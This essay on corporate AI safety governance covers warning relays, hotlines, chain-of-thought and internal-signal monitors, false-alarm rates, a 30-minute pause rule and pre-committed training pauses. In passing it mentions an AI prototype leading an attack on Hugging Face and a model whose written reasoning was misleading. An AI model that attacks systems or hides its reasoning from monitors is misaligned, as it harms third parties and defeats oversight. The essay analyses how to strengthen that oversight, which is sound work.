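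Checks like these can reveal that a company failed to measure something properly. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed internally whether it had followed the first version of its own policy. It found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best, but thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year. That review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve an evaluation that took place on time but measured the wrong thing.

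### A second route for warnings

A company can also give warnings a second route to the top. In the relay model, a warning that must pass through four levels, each of which passes it on 80% of the time, reaches the top 41% of the time. If there are two independent routes like this, at least one delivers the warning 65% of the time (1 − 0.59 × 0.59).

Adding routes helps much less if they share a cause of failure. Suppose half of all warnings are never sent because the person who noticed the problem wants better data first. If each route delivers 82% of the rest, one route alone still delivers 41% of all warnings. Two routes deliver 48%, and three deliver just under 50%.

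In that situation the company would do better to persuade more people to report early. If people raised three quarters of warnings instead of half, a single route would deliver 62% of all warnings, more than any number of additional routes could achieve. A standing rule that testers pass on surprising results within a day, marked as unconfirmed, might do this with little effort. It would also spare the engineer from deciding whether twelve successes were important enough to report.

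Hotlines are the most common second route. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million hotline reports from American listed companies. They estimated that companies with one standard deviation more hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

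The most likely explanation is that people at these companies trust the hotline, so managers hear about problems while they are still easy to fix. But the study does not show that the hotline caused the difference, because companies whose managers already listen may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits. Most of the reports were also about problems such as harassment and discrimination, which employees recognise more easily than a flaw in a test of an AI model.

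A quarter with no reports to the safety hotline does not seem like a good reason for a director to feel reassured, because it could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline. The director has particular reason to find out which if the company has recently dismissed safety researchers.

Anonymity protects people less in a small team. If five people know about a test, a manager who hears of an anonymous report about it has a one-in-five chance of guessing who sent it, and probably a better chance if he knows them well. A hotline lets staff bypass a manager who would soften their report, but they can only report dangers they know about.

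### People who can see across projects

Dangers that someone could see only by combining facts from several secret projects need a different remedy. Anthropic's promise to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees may help. If each of them had only a 2% chance of noticing that two findings are dangerous in combination, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of them would notice. This assumes that the report includes both findings and that each reader's chance of noticing doesn't depend on the others'.

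*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended an oversight board for decisions about models that a company uses only internally, and a technical team to monitor their use. It also proposed that, before staff began using a model internally, the company write an account of the model's abilities, tests and safeguards for cleared employees and relevant government agencies. One co-author, Mikita Balesni, was then at Apollo Research and was later one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed.

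Fifteen months later, a research prototype that few people at OpenAI had used led the attack on Hugging Face. A document of this kind could have collected what different teams knew about the prototype, including that it had been trained while agents were using a message board. But someone would first have had to realise that the message board was worth including.

AI could do some of this reading. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, odd training data and suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. A model with access to everything could connect facts that no cleared employee is allowed to see together. It could also make employees more guarded, because it would monitor them too. A company would have to decide who can read the model's findings, or the information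 would stay secret, only held in one place instead of several.

### Automated alerts

Automated monitoring can detect behaviour that no tester thought to look for, and it doesn't depend on employees speaking up. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For Astra-class models, the requirement covers all tool use.

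OpenAI also introduced classifiers that examine signals inside a model as it produces each token. They may still work when the model's written reasoning is misleading, as it was after Google's training error. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the extra computing was roughly 20%. If that means 20% of the computing used by the original run, monitoring uses about a sixth of the combined total.

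The difficulty is that real incidents are extremely rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a company carries out a billion runs a year, 30 of which contain a serious incident. Its monitor detects 90% of them and raises one false alarm per million harmless runs:

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 30 | 27 |
| Harmless runs | About 1 billion | About 1,000 |
| Total | 1 billion | About 1,027 |

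Only about one in 38 alerts is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.9999% of harmless runs. Someone on call would see roughly three alerts a day and could go almost two weeks without a real one. A person in that job easily learns to expect the next alert to be false.

Catching more incidents would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. If the monitor caught all 30, the share would be 2.9%. Cutting false alarms to one in ten million runs would raise it to 21%, even if the monitor caught no more incidents than it does now. Alternatively, the company could have a second monitor check every alert. If the second monitor kept 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, about 24 real alerts and 50 false ones would remain, so about a third of them would be real. But almost six incidents a year would go unnoticed instead of three. Engineers trade missed incidents against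 false alarms when they adjust the monitor's settings, and executives may never hear about it.

Nobody can count the incidents that a monitor misses, so a company has to estimate the number by staging incidents and measuring the share that goes undetected. That share would be one of the most useful numbers a board could ask for. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work.

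### The 30-minute rule

When there is a severe alert, such as one about a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects responders to pause work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the more usual burden of proof, where work continues until somebody shows that there is a real problem.

The invented figures illustrate the possible benefit of the reversal if every alert were severe. Suppose responders can disprove 95% of false alarms in 30 minutes but confirm only half of the real incidents in that time. Under OpenAI's rule, they would pause all 27 real incidents and about 50 harmless runs, roughly one a week. Under the usual practice, they would pause no harmless runs but let 13 or 14 real incidents continue. Stopping those incidents justifies 50 short interruptions, unless one of the interrupted runs is a huge training job.

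The rule might have changed what happened on 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue despite an alert. The alert was not false, and staff would have had less freedom to dismiss it as unimportant under a rule based only on whether an alert is false. But it came from a network monitoring tool rather than a chain-of-thought monitor, and OpenAI might not have rated it as severe.

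Responders may also feel pressure to call an alert false just before the deadline, particularly if a pause would delay a release. To discourage this, someone outside the team could later re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. This would help if a responder is asleep, but an overconfident responder could still dismiss a real alert.

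OpenAI is adding wider escalation rules to its incident plan. The rules set triggers by severity and will specify who may isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Clear authority over restarts would have mattered on 7 July, when the cyber tests resumed.

OpenAI does not specify in its published outline when the chief executive or the board must be told about an incident. It may not want to, since most alerts are false and leaders could not read a thousand of them. But the Medicare breach would probably have ranked low for technical severity even under the new triggers. An additional rule could cover such cases by requiring staff to tell the chief executive the same day about any break-in at a government system, however minor the damage.

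### When leaders already know

None of these routes makes leaders act on what they learn. OpenAI's executives received the emails about poor monitoring and answered that tests had to move fast. One remedy is for a company to commit in advance to a particular response, when no release depends on it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pause if a model under development reached the "Critical" level, until it had better safeguards. In summer 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, presented a Critical cybersecurity risk. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. Many Astra and cyber research projects also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard, according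 to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

It is less clear that the written commitment caused the pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but that the attack had emphasized how urgent they were. Regulators and the public were watching, so the leaders might have paused even without a framework.

A commitment like this also depends on someone declaring that the model has reached the level. A leader who wanted to avoid a pause could dispute the Safety Advisory Group's finding instead of breaking the promise. OpenAI gives the board's Safety and Security Committee oversight of such decisions. The committee can use that power only if it learns that the group and the chief executive disagreed, and the group itself would be the most reliable source.

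Leaders can also change the rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, in consultation with the trust. OpenAI presents directors with material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which may not give them a veto. Both companies promise to publish a log of changes, so a director can at least compare the rule in force when a test began with the one in force when the result came in.
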